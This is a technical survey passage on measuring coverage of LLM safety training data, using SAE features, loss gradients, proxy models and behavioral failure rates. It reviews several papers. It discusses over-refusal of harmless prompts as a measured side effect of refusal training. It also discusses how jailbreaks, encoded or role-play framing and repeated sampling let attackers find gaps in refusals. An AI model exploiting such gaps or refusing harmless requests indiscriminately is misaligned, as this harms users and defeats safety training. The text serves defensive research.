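SAEs also lose information. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that LlamaScope, a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, reproduced 73 percent of the variance in the model's activations on safety text. A coverage score based on the SAE's features leaves out the other 27 percent, which can still affect the model's reply.

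### Feature Activation Coverage

Li, Wu and colleagues call their measure Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). Let F be the features that are relevant to a task, let F_anchor be the members of F that appear in at least one example of a large reference collection, and let F_data be those that appear in at least one example of the dataset under study. Then

FAC = |F_data| / |F_anchor|

GPT-4o mini selects the relevant features by comparing each summary with a written guideline. Two human annotators checked samples of its selections, and both judged the feature relevant in 84 to 86 percent of cases.

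The figures in the paper seem to use a narrower denominator than the formula. For toxicity detection, 214 relevant features appeared in the reference collection but not in the initial training data, and the reported FAC of 81.78 percent matches 175 out of 214. The reward modeling score fits the same pattern, with 274 out of 312. On this reading, FAC measures the share of these missing features that the new data added.

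The coverage score also depends on the threshold δ. The toxicity data scored 82 percent with δ at zero and 46 percent with δ at 1.0, so nearly half of the features that counted as covered at zero appeared only weakly.

The measure leads directly to a procedure for writing new data:

1. Run the reference collection and the existing data through the model and the SAE, and list the relevant features that appear only in the reference collection.
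2. For each missing feature, give its description to a generator model and have it write several candidate examples.
3. Pick the candidate that activates the feature most and the one that activates it least, and show the generator both as a contrasting pair.
4. Have the generator write more examples, and keep those that activate the feature most strongly.

The contrasting pair helps because a description alone often fails to produce text that activates the intended feature. Without the pair, FAC on the toxicity task fell from 82 to 70 percent.

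That task is to sort user queries into toxic and harmless. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama as a classifier on 200 synthetic examples and tested it on 2,853 real queries, 7 percent of which were toxic. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reaches 100 if the classifier ranks every toxic query above every harmless one. FAC and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.95 across datasets from different synthesis methods. For the other tasks, which included following instructions and predicting human preferences, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Measures of spread in an embedding space correlated weakly and inconsistently with AUPRC.

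Datasets from different methods also differ in style, difficulty and quality, so the 0.95 correlation is weak evidence of the effect of coverage alone. A more direct experiment varied the share of missing features that the new data targeted, while training only the final classification layer. Targeting 30, 60 and 100 percent of the missing features gave AUPRCs of 45.6, 46.6 and 49.1. Performance also rose with coverage when the number of examples was fixed at 200. Coverage therefore seems to help, but less than one might expect from the correlation.

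How a developer divides up a model's activations can matter as much as which model they come from. With the same number of synthetic examples, data that covered clusters of Llama's raw activations raised AUPRC from a baseline of 39.0 to 45.6. Data built around randomly chosen SAE features reached 50.6, and data built around missing, relevant features reached 62.6. All three methods used Llama's activations, so the choice of model doesn't explain the 17-point gap between the first and the last.

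Some of those 17 points probably come from the relevance judgments rather than from the SAE, because the clustering method had no language model to identify which clusters concern toxicity. The judgments also limit what FAC can measure. The guideline for toxicity lists kinds of harm, such as violent crime, theft, defamation and self-harm. A feature that responds to role-play instructions or encoded text matches none of these, so GPT-4o mini would presumably discard it. FAC would then measure coverage of harmful topics but not of the forms in which attackers present them.

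### One model's features, another model's training

In the first of two experiments across model families, Li, Wu and colleagues used Llama's SAE to find missing features, had Llama write examples for them, and trained three classifiers on those examples. AUPRC rose by 10.15 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.57 for Mistral-7B and 16.76 for Qwen2-7B. The researchers take these gains as a sign that the three families share a feature space.

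The gains are real but hard to attribute to that, because the baseline lacked the synthetic data and relevant examples from another source might have helped too. On Llama, the best rival method in the same test gained 6.5 points, almost two thirds of the gain from the SAE data. The experiment included no rival data for Mistral or Qwen. Training also changed only a final classification layer on top of a frozen model, so the result shows that the examples help locate a boundary between toxic and harmless queries within representations each model already had.

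The second experiment bears more directly on whose space to use. It tested all 27 combinations of the three models as the source of features, the generator and the target model to be trained. No model gained most from its own features, so the target's own space is not always the best guide. Qwen gained between 1.60 and 5.13 points more from Llama's features than from its own, depending on the generator. Mistral also did best with Llama's features, and Llama did best with Mistral's.

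According to the paper, Llama's features are more informative about toxicity, and a model can be a good source of features even if it is a weaker classifier. The paper's appendices suggest a simpler factor, the length of each model's list of missing features. Mistral had the most missing features, and Qwen had the fewest that were explicitly toxic. Because the procedure writes examples for each missing feature, a longer list leads to more examples, or at least more varied ones. The relevant appendices don't specify whether the datasets were the same size across sources. Differences in list length could explain why Llama gained most from Mistral's features and why Qwen's own features did poorly. They can't explain why Mistral gained more from Llama's list than from its own longer one, unless the many ambiguous features on Mistral's list led to poor examples.

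The quality of the SAEs may differ too. Each model needs its own, and an SAE that reconstructs activations badly would make its model look like a poor source regardless of what the model represents. The paper's detailed checks of SAE quality are for Llama. Chance may also explain the smallest gain. In the first experiment, Qwen's scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points across repeated runs, so a difference of 1.60 points isn't large.

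Another possible explanation favors proxies. A model's own features can reveal a gap only if the model has a distinct feature for the missing concept. If Qwen represents two kinds of harm with a single feature, an example of one makes both look covered. Features from a model that represents them separately would show that the second is missing. This is speculative, but if it is right, a second model's features could supplement the target's even when the target's are available.

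In these experiments, only text passes from one model to another. The source's SAE produces a list of features, GPT-4o mini turns them into English descriptions, and a generator writes examples from the descriptions. Llama's contribution to Qwen's training data is therefore mainly a detailed list of topics and a filter on the finished examples. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the descriptions with those of other, randomly chosen features, AUPRC on Llama fell from 62.6 to 58.9, still about equal to the best rival method. A list of a few hundred specific harms from another source, such as an expert panel, might have worked just as well. Li, Wu and colleagues did not try one, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a shared feature space from that of shared subject matter.

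Detecting toxicity is also a different task from resisting jailbreaks, because a chat model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. These experiments did not measure refusals.

### Selecting safety prompts by feature

Li, Yu and colleagues did measure them. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), contains 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts with safe responses, selected from TRIDENT-Edge, an existing set of 19,000. The other half are prompts that look harmful but aren't, with helpful answers. To make these, one language model rewrote seed prompts until a safety classifier flagged them while a second language model still labeled them harmless.

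LlamaScope supplied the features, from layer 24 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of asking a language model which features concern safety, Li, Yu and colleagues compared how often each one appears in safety data and in Alpaca, a general set of instructions. If a feature appears in a share p of the safety prompts and a share q of the general ones, its score is

score = log[ p / (1 − p) ] − log[ q / (1 − q) ]

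with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A positive score marks the feature as safety-related.

Because the score uses logarithms, a rare feature can score high even when its frequency in safety and general prompts differs by only a few percentage points. For example, one feature might appear in 2 percent of safety prompts and 0.1 percent of general ones, and another in 52 and 50 percent. The differences are nearly equal, at 1.9 and 2 percentage points, but the first feature scores about 3.0 and the second about 0.08.

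This test is permissive. Of the 77,291 features that appear in TRIDENT-Edge, it classified 54,390 as safety-related. The 50 highest-scoring features include ones for biological weapons and self-harm, but also one for pedicures. A language model that read the feature descriptions classified only 14 percent of the 54,390 as safety-related. Still, the test's permissiveness has an advantage over FAC's guideline. It includes features that concern how people ask rather than what they ask for, which a list of harms would leave out. For example, a feature for academic roles scored highly because harmful prompts often have the user pose as a researcher.

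The algorithm selects prompts greedily, at each step adding the one that brings the most new safety features per word. It would pick a 10-word prompt with 20 new features (2 per word) over a 200-word prompt with 120 (0.6 per word). If it didn't divide by length, it would almost always pick long prompts, since they contain more features of every kind. One of its first choices was a 17-word question that touched on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability, while a rambling 212-word request with a single harmful theme ranked 18,773rd.

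To test the selection rule by itself, Li, Yu and colleagues selected 1,200 harmful prompts from a related dataset, TRIDENT-Core, in five ways. They then fine-tuned copies of a Llama 3.1 8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that drew an unsafe response.

| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, plain | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, plain | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | Jailbreak-Distillation |
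|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.73 | 8.02 | 24.34 | 3.49 | 19.68 | 21.29 |
| Fewest features | 2.00 | 6.82 | 26.36 | 2.27 | 21.76 | 20.00 |
| Embedding clusters | 1.64 | 7.46 | 24.41 | 2.70 | 17.76 | 19.35 |
| Most new features | 5.82 | 9.25 | 16.91 | 4.41 | 11.78 | 17.42 |
| Most new features per word | 0.55 | 6.35 | 17.31 | 2.23 | 10.02 | 16.77 |

Selecting by new features per word gave the lowest unsafe rate on five of the six tests, with the largest improvements on jailbreaks. On SALAD-Bench's jailbreaks, the unsafe rate was about half that of random selection. This is the best evidence so far that coverage in a model's activations helps against attacks.

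The researchers regard the poor result for the set with the fewest features as further support for coverage, but that set did about as well as the random one, with lower unsafe rates on three tests and higher rates on the other three. They also don't report how often the models refused harmless prompts, so some of the improvement could come from a model refusing more prompts of every kind.

The row for embedding clusters, which uses the general embedding model Qwen3-Embedding, differs from the greedy method in both representation space and selection rule. Clustering picks typical prompts, while the greedy rule favors unusual ones, as Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A fair comparison of the two spaces would use the same selection rule in both. The model being trained was also from the same family as the model that supplied the features, so the table does not show whether the advantage carries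 over to another family.

For the main comparison, Li, Yu and colleagues trained two models from different families, the Llama model and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on the full LIS dataset and on random selections of 2,400 examples from other datasets. They combined safety and usefulness in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of harmful prompts a model responded to safely and the percentage of harmless prompts it answered.

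| Model and training data | Safe on harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LIS | 95.62 | 72.27 | 82.32 |
| Llama, random TRIDENT-Edge | 97.74 | 47.95 | 64.34 |
| Llama, harmful prompts selected by features | 97.91 | 43.52 | 60.26 |
| Qwen, LIS | 90.27 | 84.13 | 87.09 |
| Qwen, random TRIDENT-Edge | 94.94 | 64.64 | 76.91 |

LIS has a much higher F1 on both models, but the comparison is confounded because half of LIS teaches the model to answer prompts that only look harmful, while the TRIDENT selections contain only safety data. LIS's lead comes entirely from harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, both models were less safe after training on LIS than after training on the random selection.

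The third row shows Llama after training on 2,400 harmful prompts selected by the feature method and no harmless prompts. This can be compared directly with training on the same number of random prompts from the same source, though the paper does not make the comparison. With feature selection, safety was 0.17 points higher and the rate of answers to harmless prompts was 4.4 points lower, so F1 was lower than with random selection.

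This result may be consistent with the earlier experiment. Training on random prompts already brought safety to nearly 98 percent here, which left little room for improvement. The earlier experiment used half as many examples and one tenth the learning rate, with settings chosen through a search for values that made differences between datasets visible. Feature selection seems to help when data or training is limited, but its benefit for average safety may be negligible with a few thousand examples and ordinary training.

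### Whether the data belong to the model that supplied the features

Li, Yu and colleagues argue that their data are not strongly tied to any particular model because their method uses the SAE only to describe diversity. Their main evidence is the high F1 on Qwen. But LIS's lead comes from the harmless half, and the rewriting process accounts for much of that half's character, so Qwen's F1 is little help in judging whether selection with Llama's features found the right harmful prompts for Qwen.

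In a second, more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained LlamaScope further on safety text and repeated the whole pipeline with the new features. The new dataset shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the original. F1 fell by 2.9 points on Llama and rose by 0.9 on Qwen. Quite different selections therefore led to similar overall scores, which fits the claim that the exact features don't matter much.

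It doesn't hold for individual attacks, however. With the new selection, Qwen's unsafe rate fell from 26 to 18 percent on S-Eval's jailbreaks and from 8.0 to 2.7 percent on SALAD-Bench's. Both selections used Llama's activations, and only the SAE changed. The prompts that the features pick out can therefore considerably affect the unsafe rate on particular attacks while barely changing the average over eleven benchmarks. Both halves of the dataset changed, so the harmful prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

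The original selection may also have suited Llama better than Qwen. Compared with random TRIDENT-Edge data, LIS raised the unsafe rate on S-Eval's jailbreaks from 8 to 13 percent on Llama and from 13 to 26 percent on Qwen. This could be because the selection fits its source model better than other models, or because the harmless half happened to weaken Qwen's refusals more.

No condition selected data with Qwen's own features, so we don't know how much Qwen lost, if anything, by using Llama's. Li, Wu and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found that features from another model did better, but they tested classifiers of toxic queries, and their datasets may have differed in size.

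Both papers also judge transfer by training a second model and measuring the result. Neither computes the same dataset's feature coverage in two models. That comparison would be more useful to a developer who wants to rely on a proxy's coverage score, because it would show directly whether coverage gaps in the target's features also appear in the proxy's.

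## Coverage measured with gradients

Activations describe how a model processes a text, but a developer choosing training data wants to know how each example would change the model. The loss gradient measures this more directly. Let z be a training example, meaning a prompt together with the response the model should learn. The loss l(z; θ) is low when a model with parameters θ gives that response a high probability. The gradient ∇l(z; θ) contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if they share little wording or subject matter.

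### The first-order argument

One training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇l(z; θ). If the step is small, the loss on a test case z′ falls by approximately

l(z′; θ) − l(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇l(z; θ) · ∇l(z′; θ)

The approximation ignores terms in η² and higher powers. Training on z helps with z′ if the dot product is positive, hurts if it is negative, and makes no difference to first order if it is zero. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) base the diversity measure in *Prismatic Synthesis* on this argument, which they take from earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues.

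A toy model with two parameters shows how texts with similar meanings can have nearly orthogonal gradients. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ · x)), where x holds two features of the text. The first is high for plain English requests and the second for encoded ones. The plain request for a forged prescription has x = (1, 0.05), and its encoded version has x = (0.05, 1). The loss for a refusal is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p)x. At θ = (0, 0) the model refuses half the time, so the gradients are

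- plain request: (−0.5, −0.025)
- encoded request: (−0.025, −0.5)

The two requests' gradients have a cosine of about 0.10, or an angle of 84 degrees. One step on the plain request with η = 0.2 lowers its own loss by 0.049 and the encoded request's loss by only 0.005. The formula predicts 0.050 and 0.005. An embedding model that tracks topic might give the two requests a cosine of 0.95, making the encoded request look like a near-duplicate, even though training on the plain request teaches the toy model almost nothing about the encoded one.

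Gradients also depend on the response. If the plain request were paired with a compliant answer instead of a refusal, the loss would be −log(1 − p) and the gradient would be (0.5, 0.025), exactly opposite to the refusal's. A developer using embeddings has to separate examples with refusals from those with compliant answers beforehand.

A developer who already has test cases can use the formula to choose training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the test cases. LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, made this approach well known for instruction tuning. Gradient matching can also find harmless-looking data that weaken a model's refusals, as He and colleagues showed in work covered in a later section. *GradAlign* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning by estimating one target direction from a small validation set and training on the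 candidates whose gradients align with it best. A single target direction is better suited to improving average performance than to coverage, because a rare attack with an unusual gradient contributes little to the average and could end up with no training example near it.

### G-Vendi

Jung and colleagues consider what to do when the test cases are unknown. Their hypothesis is that a training set with varied gradients will help with more of the cases that might come up. Their measure, G-Vendi, has four steps:

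1. Take a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, without training it further. For each example, compute the gradient of −log P(response | prompt).
2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Compress the gradient from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s. With high probability, this approximately preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
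4. Compute the Vendi score of the dataset, with the dot products of the compressed gradients as similarities.

As with embeddings, the computation needed for the last step grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 here.

The first-order argument uses both the length and the sign of a gradient, but this measure loses them. Dividing by length discards how much the model still has to learn from an example, and the Vendi score ignores sign. Two exactly opposite gradients have a score of 1, the same as two identical ones. In the toy model, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request would therefore count as one item, although training on them moves the model in opposite directions.

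G-Vendi also measures diversity rather than coverage, since it involves no test set. Jung and colleagues connect the two by assuming that every test case is equally likely. That assumption may be reasonable for a broad range of math problems, but attackers concentrate on whatever works.

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on data for two tasks, mathematical reasoning and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generate a pool of 1.5 million examples for each task, so that the training sets for a task shared a source and had similar quality. They drew subsets of fixed sizes from these pools, from 10,000 to 100,000 examples for math. Because random subsets would all have had about the same diversity, they built some subsets by sampling evenly across clusters,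 some by repeatedly adding near neighbors of examples already chosen, and some by mixing other subsets. They used both gradients and embeddings to build them, so that the subsets varied on both kinds of measure.

The students (the models being trained) were Llama-3.2-1B for math and DeBERTa-v3-large for inference. Each student's score was its average accuracy on seven benchmarks outside the training distribution, relative to the same model trained on the whole pool. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each measure and this score. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the datasets exactly as the students' performance does. The math figures are for subsets of 100,000 examples.

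| Measure | Math | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| Entropy of the reasoning skills used | 0.812 | not measured |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Mean pairwise distance between embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.736 | 0.664 |

The embeddings came from a model 14 times the size of the gradient proxy, so the proxy's advantage doesn't come from scale. In a separate comparison, described in a later section, the two Vendi scores ranked a pair of math datasets in opposite orders, and the students' results matched G-Vendi's ranking. The proxy's advantage is much smaller for language inference (0.05) than for math (0.15), possibly because two math problems can share a story but need different methods, while in language inference the meaning of the sentences largely determines the answer.

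On test sets from the same distribution as the data that seeded the pool, the number of examples mattered more than diversity, whereas on the outside benchmarks a diverse set of 10,000 often beat a narrow set of 100,000. If the same holds for safety data, diversity would matter most for unfamiliar attacks, and quantity for requests similar to those already in the data. But these experiments tested reasoning and language inference, not refusals or jailbreaks. Jung and colleagues also warn against using G-Vendi to compare datasets from entirely different sources, because the correlation appeared only after they controlled quality. This warning is relevant to safety datasets, which usually differ in who wrote the prompts and which model wrote the responses.

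Prismatic Synthesis, the paper's method, uses the same gradients to decide what data to add. It clusters the existing examples by gradient, has a language model write new ones, keeps only those that fall in sparse clusters, and repeats. For math, it used one cluster for every 100 examples and counted the smaller half of the clusters as sparse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting million problems averaged 75.3 percent on seven math benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose teacher model was about 20 times larger, averaged 72.8 percent.

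In a more controlled comparison, the student model stopped improving at 50,000 to 100,000 examples when trained on data from simple prompting or from prompting with varied personas, but kept improving with more Prismatic data. This supports filling sparse regions in general, but the comparison doesn't include a version that fills sparse clusters of embeddings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using gradients to define those regions.

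### Changing the proxy or the student

Gradients from two models cannot be compared directly, because a gradient has one entry per parameter and the two models' parameters don't correspond. A proxy and a target can still share the pattern of similarities among examples. Jung and colleagues tested this indirectly by recomputing G-Vendi with two other proxies on math subsets of 10,000 examples. They kept Llama-3.2-1B as the student.

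| Proxy | Rank correlation with the original G-Vendi | Rank correlation with student performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (original) | 1 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base model | 0.811 | 0.772 |

Jung and colleagues suggest that the Llama proxy did slightly better because it comes from the same base model as the student. But the difference is only 0.011, and the Llama proxy is also about twice as large, so this is weak evidence that a proxy should come from the target's family.

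The base model has the same architecture and size as the original proxy and lacks only its instruction tuning, yet its correlation with performance was 0.126 lower. It also agreed less with the original proxy than the Llama model did. In this test, the stage of training mattered more than the model family. A safety team would similarly have to choose among a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one that has already had safety training, and the three may give different measurements of coverage for the same data.

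Jung and colleagues also trained three students of different families and sizes on each of five math subsets of 10,000 examples. Subsets with higher G-Vendi scores gave better results for all three students. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of subset changed accuracy on the outside benchmarks by up to 25.4 percent. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model could thus rank training sets for a Llama model 16 times its size. However, five subsets are few, and this result doesn't establish how well the proxy would rank sets with similar scores.

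Both tests compare whole datasets. Two proxies could agree that one dataset is more diverse than another but disagree about which examples make it more diverse. A developer who wants to find the kind of request missing from a dataset needs the proxies to agree about individual examples, which neither test measures.

### Small and large models trained on the same data

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested the assumption behind small proxies more directly by training small and large models on the same data. They used ten pretraining datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four produced by selection methods. On each dataset they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and several proxies, the smallest with 40 million. They then measured how closely the proxies' losses on each of six test sets followed the reference model's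 losses as the training data changed.

The losses were highly correlated even for a 57-million-parameter proxy trained with 175 times less compute than the reference model. On some tests, the proxies did no better than chance, but their losses still followed the reference model's. A proxy that is too weak to do a task can therefore still be used to identify which data help with it.

The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less compute, agreed well with the reference model on four tests but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. Agreement on single test items also varied. The 57-million-parameter proxy matched the reference model on the great majority of items in HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion, but less well on items in SQuAD. This variation between items is more worrying for safety than the weaker agreement on whole tests, because attackers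 look for single failures.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to choose training data. They estimated from gradients how each training example would affect a test set, picked the most helpful examples, and trained the 760-million-parameter model on them. Selection with any of their proxies beat random choice, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's. The two models' losses on whole datasets agreed across far larger gaps in compute. So a proxy that ranks datasets well may be less reliable for choosing examples within them.

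An image-classification test measured how well such estimates predict a large model's loss after training on random parts of the data. The correlation was 0.21 when the estimates came from the large model itself and 0.19 when they came from proxy models a thousand times smaller. The proxies did almost as well, but even the large model's own gradients predicted its loss poorly. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in training, which no estimate could remove.

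Like Wang and colleagues' experiments, the language tests concern pretraining and prediction loss. The proxies and the reference model also shared an architecture, so the experiments provide evidence about differences in model size but not in model family.

### What a refusal's gradient contains

Math solutions differ from one problem to the next, but refusals often repeat the same few sentences. Since the loss is computed on the response, this repetition affects the gradient.

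Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives the effect for the first word of the response. Let w_r be the vector that the model's output layer assigns to the first token r of the refusal, let W be the matrix of all such vectors, and let p be the model's predicted probabilities. The gradient with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

If every refusal in the dataset starts with the same token, every gradient contains the same term −w_r. Only Wp can vary, and it varies little if the model makes similar predictions there for every prompt. Labunets measures the spread of a set of gradients by its stable rank, which is 1 when they all lie along one line. For the target tokens alone, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals open the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments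 on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model, more varied openings raised the rank of the gradients while the 80 harmful prompts stayed the same.

A developer could therefore raise a gradient-based diversity score by rewording refusals, without covering any new requests. G-Vendi may be less affected because it uses the whole response and the gradient for the parameters, but the same repetition is present.

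The reverse error could be large. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts have nothing in common, but the refusal contributes the same component to every gradient, and this component makes up 90 percent of the squared length. Any two gradients then have a cosine of 0.9. One eigenvalue is about 0.9, the other 999 are 0.0001 each, and the Vendi score is about 2.8. Subtracting the average gradient from each and rescaling to length 1 would raise the score to 999. These numbers are invented, and real prompts share more than their refusals. Still, a developer who applies G-Vendi to safety data should probably report the score before and after subtracting the average gradient.

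Real refusal gradients seem to be concentrated. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied three older chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals resembled one another, while gradients for harmless prompts paired with helpful answers were more spread out. Ten directions extracted from harmful examples accounted for 82 to 89 percent of the squared length of the average gradient on other harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues also paired the same refusals with harmless prompts as a control, and concluded that the shared refusal text does not fully explain the concentration.

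This concentration partly reflects how refusal training generalizes. By the first-order argument, when gradients are similar, learning to refuse one harmful prompt makes the model more likely to refuse the others. It can also make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues took harmless prompts that sound dangerous and computed the gradient of each with a helpful answer and with a refusal. The harmful examples' gradients were closer to the refusal gradients. By their first-order analysis, a training step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests would also push it toward refusing most of these harmless prompts. A refusal example that covers every harmful prompt in gradient space may therefore teach the model to refuse indiscriminately. A gradient measure for safety data needs both harmful and harmless test prompts, each paired with the correct response.

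### Influence measures applied to safety data

Chen and colleagues also tested the first-order argument directly. They took one step along the average gradient of 200 harmful prompts and recorded how much each of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts moved toward refusal. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.24 to 0.37, depending on the model. Conditions were favorable, since the test used no proxy and covered a single step from a known checkpoint. The predictions were better than chance but too weak to reliably identify which prompts a training example would affect. Whole datasets may be easier to compare, since errors on single examples can partly cancel out.

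An alternative is to simulate the training step and measure its effect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for 200 training pairs, half refusals of harmful prompts and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Every refusal begins with the same added sentence, "I can't provide this." The added sentence aligns the refusals with the probability that the method tracks, but by Labunets's argument it also makes their gradients more alike.

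Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, select safety data for coverage without computing gradients. Their data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between the model's preference for the first and for the second. They represent a pair by the difference

z = h(prompt, preferred response) − h(prompt, rejected response)

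where h is the model's last-layer activation, averaged over the response. To first order, the preference gap is about w · z for some direction w. If nearby pairs share the same w, then pairs with parallel differences teach roughly the same thing. The method favors pairs whose differences are large and point in new directions. It chose 30,000 of 259,000 pairs, or 11.6 percent, and training on them recovered most of the safety gains from the full set.

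This is some evidence that covering training directions works for safety data. But Zhang and colleagues took the directions from the activations of the model they then trained, so the experiment provides no evidence about proxies. It also assumes a shared w, which may fail when the data mix very different kinds of harm.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the length of the gradient, which G-Vendi discards. It addresses the different problem of fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary tasks without weakening its refusals. The method drops examples with very large gradients, which tend to undo safety training, and keeps those near the median. Two examples that G-Vendi counts as identical could therefore carry quite different risks.

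None of these studies repeats Jung and colleagues' main experiment with safety data. Doing so would mean training many models on safety datasets of equal size and quality but different gradient diversity, then comparing how well they refuse new attacks and answer harmless requests.

### Costs and sensitivity to the checkpoint

An embedding requires one forward pass through a model. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and it contains one number for each of the model's parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that calculating the influence of 80 million training examples takes about 82 times as much compute with an 8-billion-parameter model as with a 125-million-parameter one, including training the model. Gradients also require access to the weights. Computing one for a test prompt requires a response to that prompt, so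 someone must decide in advance what the model should say.

The result also depends on when in training one computes the gradient. In the toy model, a refusal's gradient is −(1 − p)x, which is close to zero once the model refuses reliably. G-Vendi then rescales it to length 1. If the proxy already refuses most harmful prompts, much of the remaining gradient may reflect differences between the proxy's usual phrasing and the dataset's, rather than anything the target still has to learn. A base model avoids this problem, but a base model was the worst proxy in Jung and colleagues' math test.

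Gradient-based scores also depend on the training method. The first-order formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's update. An example's gradient under a preference loss can also differ from its gradient when the model is trained to imitate the response, so a score computed for one method may not apply to the other.

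In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that gradient similarities along a training run are noisy because they depend on the order of the examples and on randomness in the optimizer. Their method for reasoning data uses losses instead of gradients. It first trains a LoRA adapter on a small sample. The adapter is a small add-on that changes the model along only a few directions. The method then shifts the original model along each of those directions and records every example's loss after each shift. It clusters examples with similar lists of losses and draws equally from each cluster.

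A theorem connects the losses to gradients. If two examples' losses differ by at most δ at suitably chosen points, their gradients during training differ by at most

2(√δ + ε√c) √(c₁ + … + c_r) + 2γ

Here ε is how far training has moved the model, c is the largest curvature of the loss, c₁ to c_r are the curvatures along the r LoRA directions, and γ bounds the part of each gradient outside those directions. The terms with ε and γ remain even when δ is zero. Like the constant e in the two-model bound, they allow for differences that the measurement doesn't capture.

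With 5,000 examples, Jin and colleagues' method matched the results of a filtered math dataset of 89,000. The method also selected for difficulty, so the result can't be attributed to diversity alone. For safety data, γ could be a particular concern, because an adapter trained only on plain English requests may miss the directions that matter for encoded requests. RACC's calibration set may miss them too.

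## Coverage measured by the target model's behavior

Embeddings, activations and gradients all serve to predict what a model will do after training on a dataset. A developer who can train the target may prefer to observe it. The procedure is to run the target on many prompts, record how often it fails on each, train it on the safety data, and run it again. Let F₀(x) be the failure rate on prompt x before training and F₁(x) the rate afterward. A simple measure of behavioral coverage on a set of prompts T is

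B(T) = 1 − [ Σ F₁(x) / Σ F₀(x) ]

where both sums run over the prompts in T. This is the net share of failures that training removed. If the target failed on three prompts at rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 before training and at a rate of 0.1 on each afterward, B is 1 − 0.3/1.2, or 0.75. The new failures on the third prompt count against the data.

B involves no vectors, so nobody has to choose a representation space. The developer measures the failure rate F(x), whereas distances in the two-model bound only limit how high it can be. But a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so B needs a second figure for harmless prompts. A model can also do well on its training prompts by memorizing them, so B is more informative on held-out prompts, where its value depends heavily on how the developer finds them.

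### Sampling noise

A model's replies vary from one sample to the next, so each failure rate is an estimate. With n independent samples and a true rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20 samples and a true rate of one half, this is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, so estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 would be unremarkable. The difference between two such estimates, before and after training, has a standard error of about 0.16. Averaging the failure rate over 500 prompts of this kind reduces the standard error from sampling replies to about 0.005.

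Twenty samples are too few to find rare failures. If the target fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, 20 samples have a 36 percent chance of including no failures. An attacker who tries the same prompt a hundred times will almost certainly succeed.

Selecting prompts for their high measured failure rates also introduces a bias. Suppose the target's true failure rate is 10 percent on each of 1,000 prompts, and a developer keeps the prompts that failed at least 5 times in 20. About 43 prompts will qualify by luck, with an average measured rate of 27 percent. A second measurement will give about 10 percent, so B will be about 0.6 even without any training. The developer can avoid this bias by drawing fresh samples for the "before" rate once the selection is final.

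Rules for counting successful attacks also differ. In one test, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) generated four replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. Under this rule, a failure rate of 10 percent per reply becomes an attack success rate of 34 percent, and a failure rate of 50 percent becomes 94 percent.

Collecting more samples does not correct the mistakes of the judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply is harmful. On 100 pairs of prompts and replies, Samvelyan and colleagues found that human judges agreed with each other 83 percent of the time and with GPT-4 81 percent of the time. For prompts about cyberattacks, an automatic judge counted every attack on four models as successful, while human experts counted 80 to 94 percent, depending on the model.

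### Grids and archives

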